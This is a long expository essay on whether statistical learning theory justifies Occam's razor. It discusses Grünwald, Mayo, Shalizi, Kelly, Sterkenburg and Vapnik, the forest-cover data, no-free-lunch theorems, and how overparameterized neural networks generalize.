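Grünwald also disputed the claim that every sound theory of induction must include VC theory as a special case. His counterexample is a forecaster who announces a probability of rain every day. Under logarithmic loss, a forecaster who gave probability p to what happened loses −log₂ p bits, which is 0.15 bits for a probability of 0.9 and 3.3 bits for a probability of 0.1. The same measure applies to language modelling, data compression, gambling and investing. The theory does not assume in any of these settings that the outcomes are independent or come from a fixed distribution, and he does not see how to extend VC theory to cover them.

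Suppose two forecasters predict the weather, and we know nothing about it ourselves. We can give each possible sequence of wet and dry days the average of the probabilities that the two forecasters give it. This average is at least half of the better forecaster's probability, so our total loss is at most one bit more than the better forecaster's, however many days we forecast. Similarly, a gambler who bets half of the money on each forecaster's advice ends with at least half of what the better advice would have earned. With 1,000 forecasters, the extra loss is at most 10 bits.

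In *Lucky Ockham*, the slides for his talk, Grünwald presents this as a form of the razor. The more forecasters we consider, the more data we need before the guarantee is useful. Complexity here is a property of the collection, not of any single forecaster, which is also how Vapnik thinks of capacity.

The slides also answer the objection that anyone can make any hypothesis "simple" by giving it a short codeword. Take two models of the weather. In the smaller one, the chance of rain depends only on the previous day's weather, so there are two probabilities to set. In the larger one, it depends on the previous two days, so there are four. If we round each probability to one of 100 values, the small model contains 10,000 hypotheses and the large one 100 million. No code can give every hypothesis in the large model a codeword shorter than 27 bits. But a code can give every hypothesis in the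 small model a 15-bit codeword by making the codewords for the others one bit longer. Giving the small model's hypotheses longer codewords than the rest would be pointless, because each of them also belongs to the large model. Shalizi's *Ockham Workshop, Day 1* (2012) makes the general point that one can design perverse priors that favour larger models, but there is always a healthier prior with tighter guarantees throughout.

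This answers the objection only for whole classes. As with Sterkenburg's 1,000 favourite rules, one could just as well assign the short codewords to 10,000 members of the large model picked at random. Grünwald accepts in the slides that the choice of a favoured subset is subjective.

Grünwald is right that VC theory does not cover the forecasters, but his example does not show that capacity is the wrong idea. *Statistical learning theory and Occam’s razor* lists measures of capacity for other settings, including the Littlestone dimension, for learning from examples that arrive one at a time, and Rissanen's parametric complexity, which Grünwald himself cites as an analogue of the VC dimension.

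### Mayo, Shalizi and the limits of prediction

Mayo's main objection was that learning to classify independent examples is only a small part of science. Researchers must first decide what to measure and establish that the examples are independent, and in her view the background knowledge this requires does not reduce to further classification problems. She also asked how anyone knows that trying to understand the underlying mechanisms would not improve the predictions. Cherkassky had taken her to say that statistics can learn from arbitrarily changing distributions, and she replied that she had never claimed this.

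The statistician Christian Hennig supported her with an example from his field, cluster analysis, which looks for groups that nobody has labelled. Researchers often test clustering methods by checking whether they recover known labels. But in data on gene activity, the clearest division between patients may reflect a condition nobody recorded rather than the tumour that defines the labels. A method that found the unrecorded condition would score badly on the test even though it had clustered the patients better.

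These objections do not affect Cherkassky's conclusion about Occam's razor, which he had limited to predictive modelling from data. They do count against his broader claim that realism about scientific theories is impossible because data cannot identify a true model.

Shalizi applied the razor to the choice of mechanisms. His example is a model of bacterial film growing on hard surfaces such as teeth. Food spreads through the surrounding liquid, the film absorbs it, well-fed patches expand and starved patches die. If growth depended on food through some irregular curve, the model would need many parameters to describe the curve, but Shalizi would still call it simple. If instead older film used food less efficiently, and the researchers took the size of this effect from a separate experiment, the model would have no additional adjustable parameters. The learner would have no additional choices,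 so its capacity need not rise. Shalizi would nevertheless consider the model more complex because it has one more process.

The model didn't seem to need ageing, so the researchers left it out. Shalizi thinks that leaving out unneeded processes is the core of Occam's razor in scientific modelling, and he doubts that parameter counts, capacity or description length capture it. But he could not say what justifies the practice, beyond a taste for tidy models or Kelly's argument that the razor shortens the route to the truth.

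Mayo gives her answer in *Further Reflections on Simplicity* (Error Statistics, 2012). In her philosophy of statistics, data support a claim only if they have tested it severely, meaning that the test would probably have exposed the claim if it were false. If a model without ageing has passed such tests, the same data have barely tested a model that adds ageing. Scientists should leave ageing out because they lack evidence for it, and simplicity plays no part. Similarly, she says, evidence that a storm caused a power cut is not evidence that the storm caused it and that physicists have discovered a new particle.

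Mayo's reply explains why nobody should assert that film ages, but it does not fully justify the model, which treats old and new film alike and so assumes that age makes no difference. If the data provide no test for ageing, they provide no test of that assumption either. Severity supports making no claim about ageing, but a working model has to treat old film in some way.

### Kelly's argument from changes of mind

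Kelly's defence of the razor does not depend on prediction. He and Conor Mayo-Wilson complain that the usual arguments do not explain how a preference for simplicity could lead to true theories unless the truth is already simple. In the earlier *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation* (2005), Kelly surveys the textbook justifications and finds them all "wishful, circular, or irrelevant". He argues instead that scientists who follow the razor change their minds fewer times before they reach the truth, even if the truth is complex. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson call this result the Ockham efficiency theorem in *Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods*.

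Shalizi's *Ockham Workshop, Day 2* (2012) summarizes a talk at the workshop in which the computer scientist Oliver Schulte explained the idea. One hypothesis is simpler than another if some observations would refute it but not the other, and no observations would do the reverse. "All swans are edible" is simpler than "some swans are poisonous", because a poisonous swan refutes the first but no number of edible swans refutes the second.

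Suppose a scientist starts by believing that some swans are poisonous, but every swan examined so far is edible. The scientist must eventually switch to "all swans are edible", or they would never reach the truth if all swans are in fact edible. If a poisonous swan then turns up, the scientist has to switch back, for a second change of mind. A scientist who starts with "all swans are edible" never needs more than one. The theorem extends this reasoning to longer chains of hypotheses, without assuming that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true.

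The audience tested the idea on a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. In the puzzle, an emerald is "grue" if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or examines it later and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two descriptions lead to different predictions about emeralds examined after that date. Shalizi reports that the participants thought "all emeralds are green" was simpler if one describes the data in terms of green and blue, but not in terms of grue and its counterpart, "bleen".

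In a comment on Grünwald's post, Schulte argued that codes have the same problem. If 0 stands for green and 1 for blue, "all emeralds are green" gives 000000 and "all emeralds are grue" might give 000111. If 0 stands for grue and 1 for bleen, the two strings are swapped. Counting changes of mind works better if the colour might switch on any date. A scientist who expects green forever changes at most once, when the first blue emerald appears. A scientist who bets on a switch at the hundredth emerald may have to change when it is green and again when a later one is blue. The emeralds are the same in either vocabulary, so renaming the colours doesn't affect the count.

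*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* lists Kelly's three objections to risk minimization in a footnote. Risk minimization concerns passive prediction, not true theories. Its account of overfitting depends on noise in the data, although scientists also prefer simple theories when measurements are exact. And people act on their beliefs, which can change the distribution that the guarantee assumes is fixed. For example, stained fingers may predict lung disease well, but scrubbing them does not prevent it.

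Kelly's theorem only limits the number of changes of mind in the worst case. It does not guarantee that the theory scientists hold today is true or even close to true. Shalizi found Kelly's account the most promising at the workshop, but did not see how to make it work with properly statistical data.

### Sterkenburg's sea-bass camera

Philosophers had already discussed whether low capacity should be called simplicity. The Princeton philosopher Gilbert Harman and his engineering colleague Sanjeev Kulkarni introduced many of them to Vapnik's theory in *Reliable Reasoning* (2007). They hold that the theory does not support the ordinary preference for simple hypotheses. They regard the VC dimension as a better measure of falsifiability than Popper's, and Sterkenburg observes that they seem to resist linking it to simplicity. Abstracta's *Special Issue III* (2009) contains their summary of the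 book and a comment by Glenn Shafer, who doubted that examples are often independent draws from one distribution.

Sterkenburg argues that the theory does support a preference for simplicity, as a means to an end. The first part of the argument appeared in 2025. The second, a preprint on regularization dated October 2025, uses an example in which conservationists want to count the sea bass passing through a narrow strait in a river. An underwater camera photographs everything that moves, and software measures each picture's average brightness and the size of its main object. Both numbers run from 0 to 1, so each picture is a point in a square. People label a sample of pictures as "sea bass" or "not sea bass", and a learning method must then draw a curve that separates the two.

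The conservationists want two guarantees from the method. The first, which Sterkenburg calls a "what-you-see-is-what-you-get" guarantee, is that the training error will be a good guide to the true risk. The second, a reliability guarantee, is that the method will probably find a rule nearly as good as the best in the class. Both can hold for every distribution only if the class has a finite VC dimension, and they become stronger as that dimension falls. Anyone who wants them therefore has a reason to follow the norm "keep the hypothesis class simple". This norm favours straight lines over quadratic curves and rules out the class of all polynomial curves, which has infinite VC dimension.

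The argument holds even if no straight line separates sea bass from everything else. Suppose the best line mislabels 30 percent of 10,000 training pictures. The capacity term for lines is 0.06, so the true risk is probably between 24 and 36 percent, and the conservationists learn that lines are not good enough. If they had used a class that can fit any labels, it would have made no errors on the training pictures, and they could not have learned from that whether it was good enough.

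Taken to its extreme, the norm leads to a class with a single rule, which has a VC dimension of zero and leaves nothing to learn. Sterkenburg replies that the conservationists also have to choose a class that they expect, from their knowledge of fish and cameras, to contain a good rule, and this favors a larger class. They often know too little to commit to a small class, as is usual in modern machine learning.

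The preprint therefore turns to structural risk minimization and a second norm, "trade fit for simplicity". The conservationists list classes of curves in advance and divide the permitted chance of failure among them. If they give straight lines half of a 5 percent chance, quadratic curves a quarter and so on, the results for 1,000 pictures might look like this. The training errors are invented, and the penalties come from Vapnik's bound:

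| Highest degree of the curve | VC dimension | Training error | Capacity penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (straight line) | 3 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.38 |

The method chooses the quadratic curve, although the curve of degree four makes fewer mistakes on the training pictures. In return, it provides a guarantee for the whole list, which includes every polynomial. Minimizing the training error over all polynomials would provide no guarantee, because whatever the labels, some polynomial curve fits them, provided that no two pictures occupy the same point. A learner who wants to keep every polynomial available and still have a guarantee must sometimes accept a worse fit, however jagged the true boundary is. Sterkenburg concludes that this justifies simplicity as a method, without assuming that the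 truth is simple or that simplicity is valuable in itself.

Sterkenburg is careful about which guarantee he relies on. Harman and Kulkarni had mentioned only that structural risk minimization approaches the best possible error as data accumulate without limit. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson criticized them for this, and Sterkenburg agrees that this guarantee is weak. If the possible pictures can be numbered in a list, even a method that memorizes the training pictures and answers "not a sea bass" to all others will eventually approach the best possible error.

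He relies instead on a bound for a given sample size. The chosen rule's true risk is at most the true risk of the best rule on the list plus twice the penalty for that rule's class. If the best rule is a quadratic curve with a true risk of 0.08, then with 100,000 pictures the chosen rule's true risk is at most about 0.13. The conservationists can be sure that the bound holds, but they can't calculate this figure because they don't know which class contains the best rule.

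### Three tests of the argument

All these guarantees are relative to the list of classes. *Simple models in complex worlds* (2022), by Francesco Bargagli Stoffi and two colleagues, examines this by comparing structural risk minimization with plain minimization of the training error. They found that structural risk minimization has better guarantees if a rule in the simple class produced the data, and that plain minimization does if a rule in the complex class produced them. It may seem, then, that preferring simplicity helps only in a simple world.

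As with the favourite rules in a code, however, the possible loss is much smaller than the possible gain. If the conservationists treat all quadratic curves, including straight lines, as one class, the penalty with 1,000 pictures is 0.213 for every rule. If they list the straight lines separately and divide the chance of failure equally between the two classes, the penalty falls to 0.166 for a straight line and rises only to 0.214 for the other curves. *Statistical learning theory and Occam’s razor* makes a similar comparison but leaves open which choice is better, because that depends on the unknown distribution.

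The user also chooses the order of the classes, and the theory does not require that order to look simple. The conservationists could instead favour rules that compare a weighted sum of size squared and brightness squared with a threshold. These rules draw ellipses and hyperbolas centred on one corner of the square. They are quadratic curves too, and their VC dimension is three, the same as for straight lines, so the penalties would be the same. Someone who had recorded the squares of the two measurements would see these rules as the straight ones.

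Sterkenburg accepts that the theory cannot justify one way of dividing the polynomials over another. He claims only that some such order is necessary and that the penalty must rise with capacity. This does constrain the choice, but much less than "prefer the straight line" would. The choice between lines and ellipses has to come from knowledge about sea bass, as Norton would say.

The order also has to be fixed before anyone sees the data. Otherwise, someone could look at the 1,000 pictures, draw a wild curve that fits them all, and announce a class that contains only that curve. The class has a VC dimension of zero, but the guarantee does not cover it. Forster and Sober had raised the corresponding puzzle for AIC. Sterkenburg answers that the guarantees concern what a method will probably do on unseen samples, so they support advice about methods and not a verdict on a particular curve afterwards.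 This restricts the argument considerably, because scientists often invent a theory after seeing the evidence and then ask whether its simplicity counts in its favour, and the guarantees do not apply to that case.

Finally, capacity belongs to classes of rules, whereas the razor usually compares single theories. Sterkenburg does not try to reconcile the two. He argues that any measure of a single hypothesis's simplicity depends on how the hypothesis is described, as the squared measurements illustrate, but the capacity of a class does not. The philosopher Daniel Steel noticed one apparent exception. The VC dimension falls if we treat every pair of pictures as a single example. Sterkenburg replies that the number of examples falls too, so the relation between capacity and sample size stays the same.

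The drawback of this robustness is that a class of a few contorted curves counts as "simple", as the eight convoluted rules did, while a line's straightness doesn't count in its favor if it belongs to a rich class. Sterkenburg admits that the result is more minimal than people might have hoped for from an argument for Occam's razor. He also doubts that methods of this kind can explain why astronomers preferred Copernicus to Ptolemy.

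### How much of the dispute is about words

The disagreement between Cherkassky and Sterkenburg is largely over the word "simple". Both accept the same theorems, both would penalize capacity in the sea-bass problem, and neither thinks the number of parameters is what matters. Calling a low-capacity class simple doesn't change the bounds or the choice of rule. Sterkenburg uses the word because a class that can fit anything is complicated in one familiar sense, and he grants that there are other reasonable senses.

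The choice of word can still mislead. People who hear that learning theory supports Occam's razor will probably conclude that the tidier of two theories is more likely to be true, which none of the theorems shows. Cherkassky has a point about the confusion. But his claim that the razor is irrelevant misleads in the other direction, because structural risk minimization involves giving up some fit for a less flexible class, as statisticians do when they fit a line instead of a high-degree polynomial.

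Other disagreements at the workshop would remain even if everyone defined "simple" the same way. Elliott Sober suggested that parsimony is probably many different things in different sciences, and that wherever it is legitimate, it serves some more compelling goal. In a comment on Error Statistics' *More from the Foundations of Simplicity Workshop* (2012), Forster similarly listed accurate prediction of the next case, agreement between independent measurements, probable truth and informative truth as separate goals, and argued that different definitions of simplicity can each be right for a different goal. Vapnik and Kelly disagree about which of these goals science should have.

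Forster's own talk, as Shalizi describes it, shows why the goal matters. Suppose the Earth, Mars and Jupiter move in circles around the Sun. An astronomer who keeps the Earth at the centre can predict the same positions in the sky by using one circle for the Sun and two for each of the other planets, a large circle and a smaller one, or epicycle, that moves along it. Three of these five circles must take exactly one year to complete, for no apparent reason. Forster imagined a modern Ptolemy who notices this pattern in the data and, using a criterion such as AIC, requires the three periods to be equal.

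The two astronomers now have the same set of possible predictions, so their theories have the same capacity, and someone who only wants to know where Mars will be tonight has no reason to choose between them. But the modern Ptolemy cannot explain why the three periods agree, or why Mars and Jupiter appear to move backwards only when they are opposite the Sun. He would also have no reason to expect Venus to show phases like the Moon's, which nobody could see before the telescope. A learner could not have found that fact in records of planetary positions, however many there were.

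## Forest-cover data and the claim that the world is not simple

Vapnik accepts the loss of explanation that troubled Forster, because he thinks many problems have no simple explanation. He made the case in an interview for a learning-theory website, probably in 2007 or 2008, since he mentions Harman and Kulkarni's 2007 book as recent. He said that philosophy had until recently assumed that the world is simple, and that machine learning had supplied the first examples where it is not. One was a "forest" problem with few dimensions. With 15,000 training examples, learners label 85 to 87 percent of new cases correctly, and with 500,000 they reach 98 percent. He concluded that a good rule exists but "cannot be described by a very few parameters".

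### Half a million patches of Colorado

Vapnik did not say where the data came from, but they are almost certainly a public data set on forests in northern Colorado. *Parallel Support Vector Machines*, by Graf, Cosatto, Vapnik and colleagues, used it under the name FOREST. *Covertype* (1998), the data set's page in the machine-learning archive at the University of California, Irvine (UCI), describes 581,012 cells of 30 by 30 metres in four wilderness areas. The task is to predict which of seven types of tree cover grows in each cell.

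The inputs are 12 measures, such as elevation, slope, soil type and distance to the nearest road. They become 54 columns when each of the 40 soil types and four wilderness areas gets its own yes-or-no column. UCI's *Forest CoverType* (1998) lists 283,301 cells of lodgepole pine. Graf and colleagues asked only whether a cell was lodgepole pine or something else, so a classifier that always answered "something else" would be right 51 percent of the time.

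### What a learning curve can show

A learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of examples, depends on the learner as well as on the rule to be learned. Collobert, Bengio and Bengio, in *A Parallel Mixture of SVMs for Very Large Scale Problems*, trained several learners on the same 100,000 forest cells. One was a "gated mixture", in which 50 support vector machines each learn from part of the data and a neural network decides how much weight each machine gets for a given cell. The table sets their results beside the other figures for these data:

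| Learner | Training cells | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not stated | 15,000 | 85–87% | Vapnik's interview |
| Neural network | 100,000 | 81.9% | Collobert and colleagues |
| One support vector machine | 100,000 | 83.2% | Collobert and colleagues |
| Gated mixture | 100,000 | 90.7% | Collobert and colleagues |
| Support vector machine | 186,000 | 91.6% | Graf and colleagues |
| Not stated | 500,000 | 98% | Vapnik's interview |

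Learners trained on the same examples differed in accuracy by almost nine percentage points. The single support vector machine did worse with 100,000 cells than Vapnik's learners did with 15,000. The forest was the same throughout, so these differences are not evidence of how complicated its rule is.

A very simple rule can also produce a curve like Vapnik's. Let x be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let the label be +1 if sin(4000πx) is positive and −1 otherwise. This rule has one parameter and divides the interval into 4,000 stripes. A nearest-neighbour classifier gets about 87 percent of new points right with 15,000 examples and 99.6 percent with 500,000. A learner who searched only rules of the form sin(ax), with a up to 20,000, would need about 1,000 examples to be guaranteed 90 percent accuracy. The nearest-neighbour classifier improves slowly because it has to learn each stripe separately.

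A weaker form of Vapnik's inference is sound. If a learner had tried a class of VC dimension 10 and found a rule in it that mislabelled only 2 percent of the 15,000 training cells, the sharper version of his bound would guarantee an accuracy of about 94 percent on new cells. So if nobody did better than 87 percent, nobody had found such a rule in such a class. This is evidence against the simple classes people had thought of, but not against all simple classes.

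The geography of the data may also explain part of the improvement. The cells cover about 523 square kilometres, and 500,000 of them are 86 percent of the total. If the training cells were picked at random and the map has few gaps, a typical test cell had almost seven of its eight neighbours in the training set. With 15,000 training cells, the average was 0.2. The inputs do not include coordinates, but elevation and the distances to roads, water and past fires nearly determine a cell's position. Trees of one kind grow in patches, so a learner could reach a high accuracy largely by matching each cell to nearby training cells. That would be a real achievement on these four areas, but it would not show that the learner had found a complicated law of tree growth that also holds elsewhere.

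Some simple statements can also be made about the forest. According to UCI, the low-lying Cache la Poudre area tends to have ponderosa pine, Douglas fir and cottonwood, while Neota, probably the highest area, has mainly spruce and fir. Elevation therefore explains a good deal about which trees grow where, and the difficult cases are the ones it doesn't explain.

### A philosophy of science for a complex world

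Vapnik (2006) had already set out the philosophy behind the forest example in the third chapter of the Afterword, *Noninductive Methods of Inference*. He describes classical science as an instrument for a simple world. Biologists and social scientists, impressed by physics, tried to explain phenomena that depend on many factors with models that have only a few. In his view, a science of such phenomena has to replace questions that the data cannot settle with less ambitious ones that they can, which in many cases means giving up explanation.

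Vapnik illustrates the change with Einstein's remark "Subtle is the Lord, but malicious He is not". He takes it to mean that people cannot understand God's thoughts (the laws of nature) but can still act well. He admits in a footnote that Einstein surely meant instead that the laws are hard but not impossible to discover.

Vapnik's practical advice is an "imperative": when solving a problem, do not solve a more general problem as an intermediate step. A forester who wants to know the cover of 81,012 unmapped cells does not need a rule for every possible cell. Vapnik calls the direct approach transductive inference. It goes straight from the labelled cases to the unlabelled ones, whereas ordinary inductive learning first derives a general rule from the labelled cases and then applies it to the others.

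Suppose a learner has the weight and height of 100 people with known labels and of 20 people without. Infinitely many straight lines could divide these people into two classes, but the learner can group together lines that agree on the labels of all 120. If no three of the points lie on a line, there are only 14,282 such groups. The learner measures the size of each group by the widest margin that any line in it achieves on the 120 points. It then looks for a large group that also classifies the 100 labelled people well, and uses that group to label the other 20.

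This approach avoids the problem that undermined the original proof for the digit machines, where the learner could measure margins only after seeing the training data. Here the learner orders the groups using all 120 points, without regard to which of them have labels. The ordering is valid if the 100 labelled people are a random selection from the 120. Vapnik adds that the proof of his bound for inductive learning already contains the transductive problem. The proof first limits the difference in error between two samples, then draws a conclusion about the whole source, and transductive inference needs only the first step.

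The method also did well on data from a 2001 drug-research competition, in which participants predicted the activity of 634 molecules from 1,909 labelled ones, each described by 139,351 yes-or-no features. The winner among 119 competitors had an accuracy of 68.1 percent. An ordinary support vector machine reached 74.5 percent, and a transductive one 82.3 percent. Vapnik stresses that switching to transductive inference added more accuracy than switching from the winner's method to support vector machines. But the theory assumes that the test molecules are a random part of the whole set, and data from drug research often violate this, so the theorem may not explain the gain. The transductive calculation also has no unique solution, which makes it hard to carry out.

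Transductive inference weakens the case for looking for a simple law, because the learner never states a law. But the learner must still choose among the 14,282 labellings, and it prefers those with a wide margin. Vapnik's imperative, not to solve a more general problem than the task requires, resembles a razor that applies to questions instead of hypotheses.

Vapnik still leaves some room for explanation. In a method halfway between the two kinds of inference, the learner finds one general direction from the training data and then sets a separate threshold for each new case. He compares this with a doctor who scores a possible cancer by general principles, the only part that needs explaining, and then adjusts the threshold to the patient's family history.

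### Prior knowledge as invariants

In his later work, Vapnik looks for a way to learn complicated rules from fewer examples. *Rethinking Statistical Learning Theory* (2019), written with Rauf Izmailov, adds prior knowledge through "statistical invariants", conditions that a rule must satisfy before the learner considers how well it fits. Someone who knows the subject chooses a function of the inputs, called a predicate. Over the training examples, the average of the predicate times the rule's output must then equal the average of the predicate times the true label.

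In the forest-cover data, let the label be 1 for lodgepole pine and 0 otherwise. If the predicate is always 1, the rule must call the correct number of training cells pine. If the predicate is elevation, the elevations of the cells the rule calls pine must add up to the same total as those of the real pine cells. Each condition excludes some rules, which can lower the capacity of the remaining set, and the learner then picks a rule from that set.

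Someone has to find good predicates, just as someone has to find good orderings of classes. In a 2020 conversation, recorded in Swell AI's *Transcript for Vladimir Vapnik*, Vapnik pointed out that one predicate gives different invariants on different data. He guessed that there may be far fewer predicates than invariants, though he said he did not know. If he is right, a few ideas lie behind many complicated rules. That is closer to what defenders of simplicity believe than his remarks on the forest-cover data suggest.

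### When a penalty on capacity costs examples

A learner who penalises capacity might do worse in complex worlds. Bargagli Stoffi, Cevolani and Gnecco (2022), in *Simple Models in Complex Worlds*, work out when this happens. They consider two classes of rules for predicting a number, a simple one with VC dimension h_S and a complex one with a larger VC dimension h_C. A rule in one of the two classes generates the data, with random noise added. The learner finds the best-fitting rule in each class, then chooses between them either by training error alone or by training error plus a capacity penalty.

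Let Δ be the difference between the lowest true risks achievable in the two classes, and let ε_S and ε_C be the penalties, which shrink as examples accumulate. The learner picks the right class with the required confidence if the following condition holds:

| Method | Simple class is right | Complex class is right |
|---|---|---|
| Training error only | ε_S + ε_C < \|Δ\| | ε_S + ε_C < \|Δ\| |
| Training error plus penalty | 2ε_S < \|Δ\| | 2ε_C < \|Δ\| |

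The penalty is always larger for the complex class, so 2ε_S is the smallest of the three sums and 2ε_C the largest. With VC dimensions of 10 and 50, errors measured on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference Δ of 0.2 and 95 percent confidence, about 22,000 examples are enough without a penalty, whichever class is right. With a penalty, about 9,000 are enough if the simple class is right and about 43,000 if the complex class is right. Given enough data, both methods choose correctly.

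These figures are sufficient numbers of examples, and the paper acknowledges that fewer may be enough. The abstract says that a preference for simple models "provably slows down" learning in some situations, but the theorems compare guarantees rather than the numbers of examples actually needed. Choosing the right class is also a different goal from predicting well. When data are scarce, a rule from the wrong class can predict better than a badly estimated rule from the right one, as the parabola did for the pendulums.

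The result also assumes that the learner knows the size of Δ, or at least a lower limit on it, and so can tell when to stop collecting examples. The order of the three requirements is the same for any Δ, however. More importantly, the result assumes that neither class contains the other. This rules out comparing straight lines with parabolas, which is the standard case for the razor, as well as the nested sequences that Vapnik uses. If one class contains the other, the larger class always fits at least as well, so a learner who looks only at training error has no reason to choose the smaller one.

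Even in a complex world, the theorem is not an argument against structural risk minimization with large samples. The method's penalty shrinks as the sample grows, so it could select a modest class for 15,000 forest cells and a much larger one for 500,000.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert published in 1996, go further. They show that all learning methods have the same expected performance on unseen cases when averaged over every possible problem.

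Three forest cells, A, B and C, are enough to show why. Each is either pine or not, so there are eight possible forests. Two learners see that A and B are pine and have to predict C. One follows the razor and says "pine", because a uniform forest is simplest. The other does the opposite and says "not pine". Two of the eight forests fit these observations, one with pine in C and one without, so each learner is right in one of them. The same is true whatever A and B are.

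The razor does better only if some forests are more likely than others. Suppose the two uniform forests have a probability of 1/4 each and the other six 1/12 each. After two pine cells, the third has a 75 percent probability of being pine. If the uniform forests instead have a probability of 1/20 each and the others 3/20 each, that probability falls to 25 percent, and the contrary learner does better. The data on A and B cannot establish which set of probabilities is right.

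This applies to every preference, including those for wide margins, large groups of rules and complicated hypotheses, so it gives Vapnik no advantage over defenders of the razor. It also doesn't contradict his bound, which holds for every source. Giving all possible worlds equal weight amounts to deciding each label by a coin toss. With 10,000 such labels, the best straight line would still mislabel nearly half of the training examples. Its training error would be close to its true risk, as the bound implies, but both would be high.

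### Simple methods without a simple world

In *Is Ockham's Razor Losing Its Edge?*, a wider review of scientific practice, Marina Dubova and colleagues (2025) also find that simplicity is useful for some purposes and not for others. They point to the success of very complex models in predicting protein structures and forecasting the climate. They treat parsimony as a stand-in for other qualities, such as accurate prediction, ease of interpretation, economy of resources and usefulness in guiding new research, and conclude that scientists sometimes need complex models and that simple and complex models can complement each other. A forest rule that is 98 percent accurate but unreadable would be good for prediction and poor for interpretation.

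Sterkenburg's argument also allows someone to accept Vapnik's claim that the world is not simple and still prefer simplicity as a method. Before the no-free-lunch theorems, Wolpert (1990) offered a different justification in *The Relationship Between Occam's Razor and Convergent Guessing*. He accepted that the razor's value depends on the problems found in our universe, and that it may be impossible to prove the razor from first principles. Instead, he linked it to the assumption people make whenever they collect more data, that their guesses will improve on average. He proved that if this assumption is true, the razor is also likely to improve guesses when samples are large enough.

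Wolpert's razor treats a guess as simplest when the largest number of the learner's possible settings would make it. He considered counts of parameters or bits irrelevant to accuracy because they describe how a learner works, not what it guesses. Vapnik similarly prefers large groups of rules that give the same labels, although he measures size by the margin. Vapnik took the rise from 86 to 98 percent on the forest cells as evidence against a simple world, but it is the kind of improvement that Wolpert's argument requires.

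## Neural networks with more parameters than training examples

Vapnik took the forest-cover results as a sign that good rules can be too complicated to describe with a few parameters. Neural networks are the extreme case, since they often have many more parameters than training examples, fit every example, and still predict well. Counting parameters cannot explain this, and neither can Vapnik's original theory, because the VC dimension of such a network is too large for his bound to guarantee anything.

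A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common choice, outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The weights are the free parameters. Training usually uses stochastic gradient descent, which takes a few examples at a time and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error on them.

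The parameter version of Occam's razor is to choose the smallest network that fits the data. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018) reports that, among the networks it compares, the one that predicted best had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the simplest one that fit the training data.

### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories such as ships and frogs, with 50,000 images for training. They trained several networks on it. They then replaced every training label with one drawn at random from the ten categories and trained the same networks again with the same settings. These are the results without any regularization:

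| Network | Weights | Test accuracy after true labels | Test accuracy after random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception, small version | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 10.61% |

In every run the network fitted at least 99.3 percent of its training labels. With random labels, test accuracy was no better than guessing because there was nothing to learn, but training took only slightly longer than usual. The networks also fitted labels attached to random noise instead of photographs. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95.2 percent of the random labels.

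When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted every training label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks had memorized the false labels while learning from the true ones.

The usual forms of regularization made little difference. Together, a penalty on the size of the weights and randomly cropped copies of the images raised Inception's accuracy from 85.75 to 89.05 percent. In structural risk minimization, the penalty lets a learner use a rich class safely. Zhang and colleagues concluded that for these networks regularization is neither necessary for good predictions nor enough to ensure them.

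### Why Vapnik's bound is no help

Every quantity in Vapnik's bound, including the training error and the VC dimension, is the same whether Inception is trained on true labels or random ones. The network trained on random labels misclassifies 90 percent of new images, so any bound that uses only these quantities and holds for both networks must be at least 90 percent. Such a bound cannot explain why the network trained on true labels misclassifies only 14 percent.

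The experiment also gives a rough figure for the VC dimension. Splitting the ten categories into two groups of five turns each network into a two-label classifier, and the random labels stay random. A class that could produce fewer than half the 2^50,000 possible labellings would fail to fit a random labelling more than half the time, but the networks fitted random labels almost perfectly. By Vapnik and Chervonenkis's counting argument, a class that can produce more than half the labellings of 50,000 points has a VC dimension of at least 25,000. With 50,000 examples, the capacity term is then at least 1.09, so the bound allows an error rate above 100 percent.

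Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels to any n points described by d measurements. For 50,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, that is 103,072 weights, less than a tenth as many as any network in the table has. The theorem applies only to a network of a particular shape, but it shows how few weights can be enough to memorise a data set.

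Perhaps training finds only a small part of the rules a network can express, so that its effective capacity is low. The random labels count against this too, because the same training procedure found rules that memorised them. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) adds an argument about noisy labels. Suppose a tenth of all labels are wrong at random. Every rule then has a true risk of at least 0.10, but a network that fits every training label has a training error of zero. The gap is therefore at least 0.10 however many examples there are, and no valid bound on it can be lower.

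*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, concludes that bounds based on architecture alone are usually too weak. An informative bound also has to use something else, such as margins, the size of the weights, compression or the structure of the data.

### Double descent

On the classical view, the test error forms a U as the number of parameters grows. It first falls as the class comes to include better rules and then rises as the learner fits noise. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, continued the curve past the point at which the class can fit every training example, which they call the interpolation threshold:

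| Number of parameters | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Very small | High | High |
| Bottom of the U | Moderate | Low |
| At the threshold | Just reaches zero | Peak |
| Far beyond the threshold | Zero | Falls again, typically below the bottom of the U |

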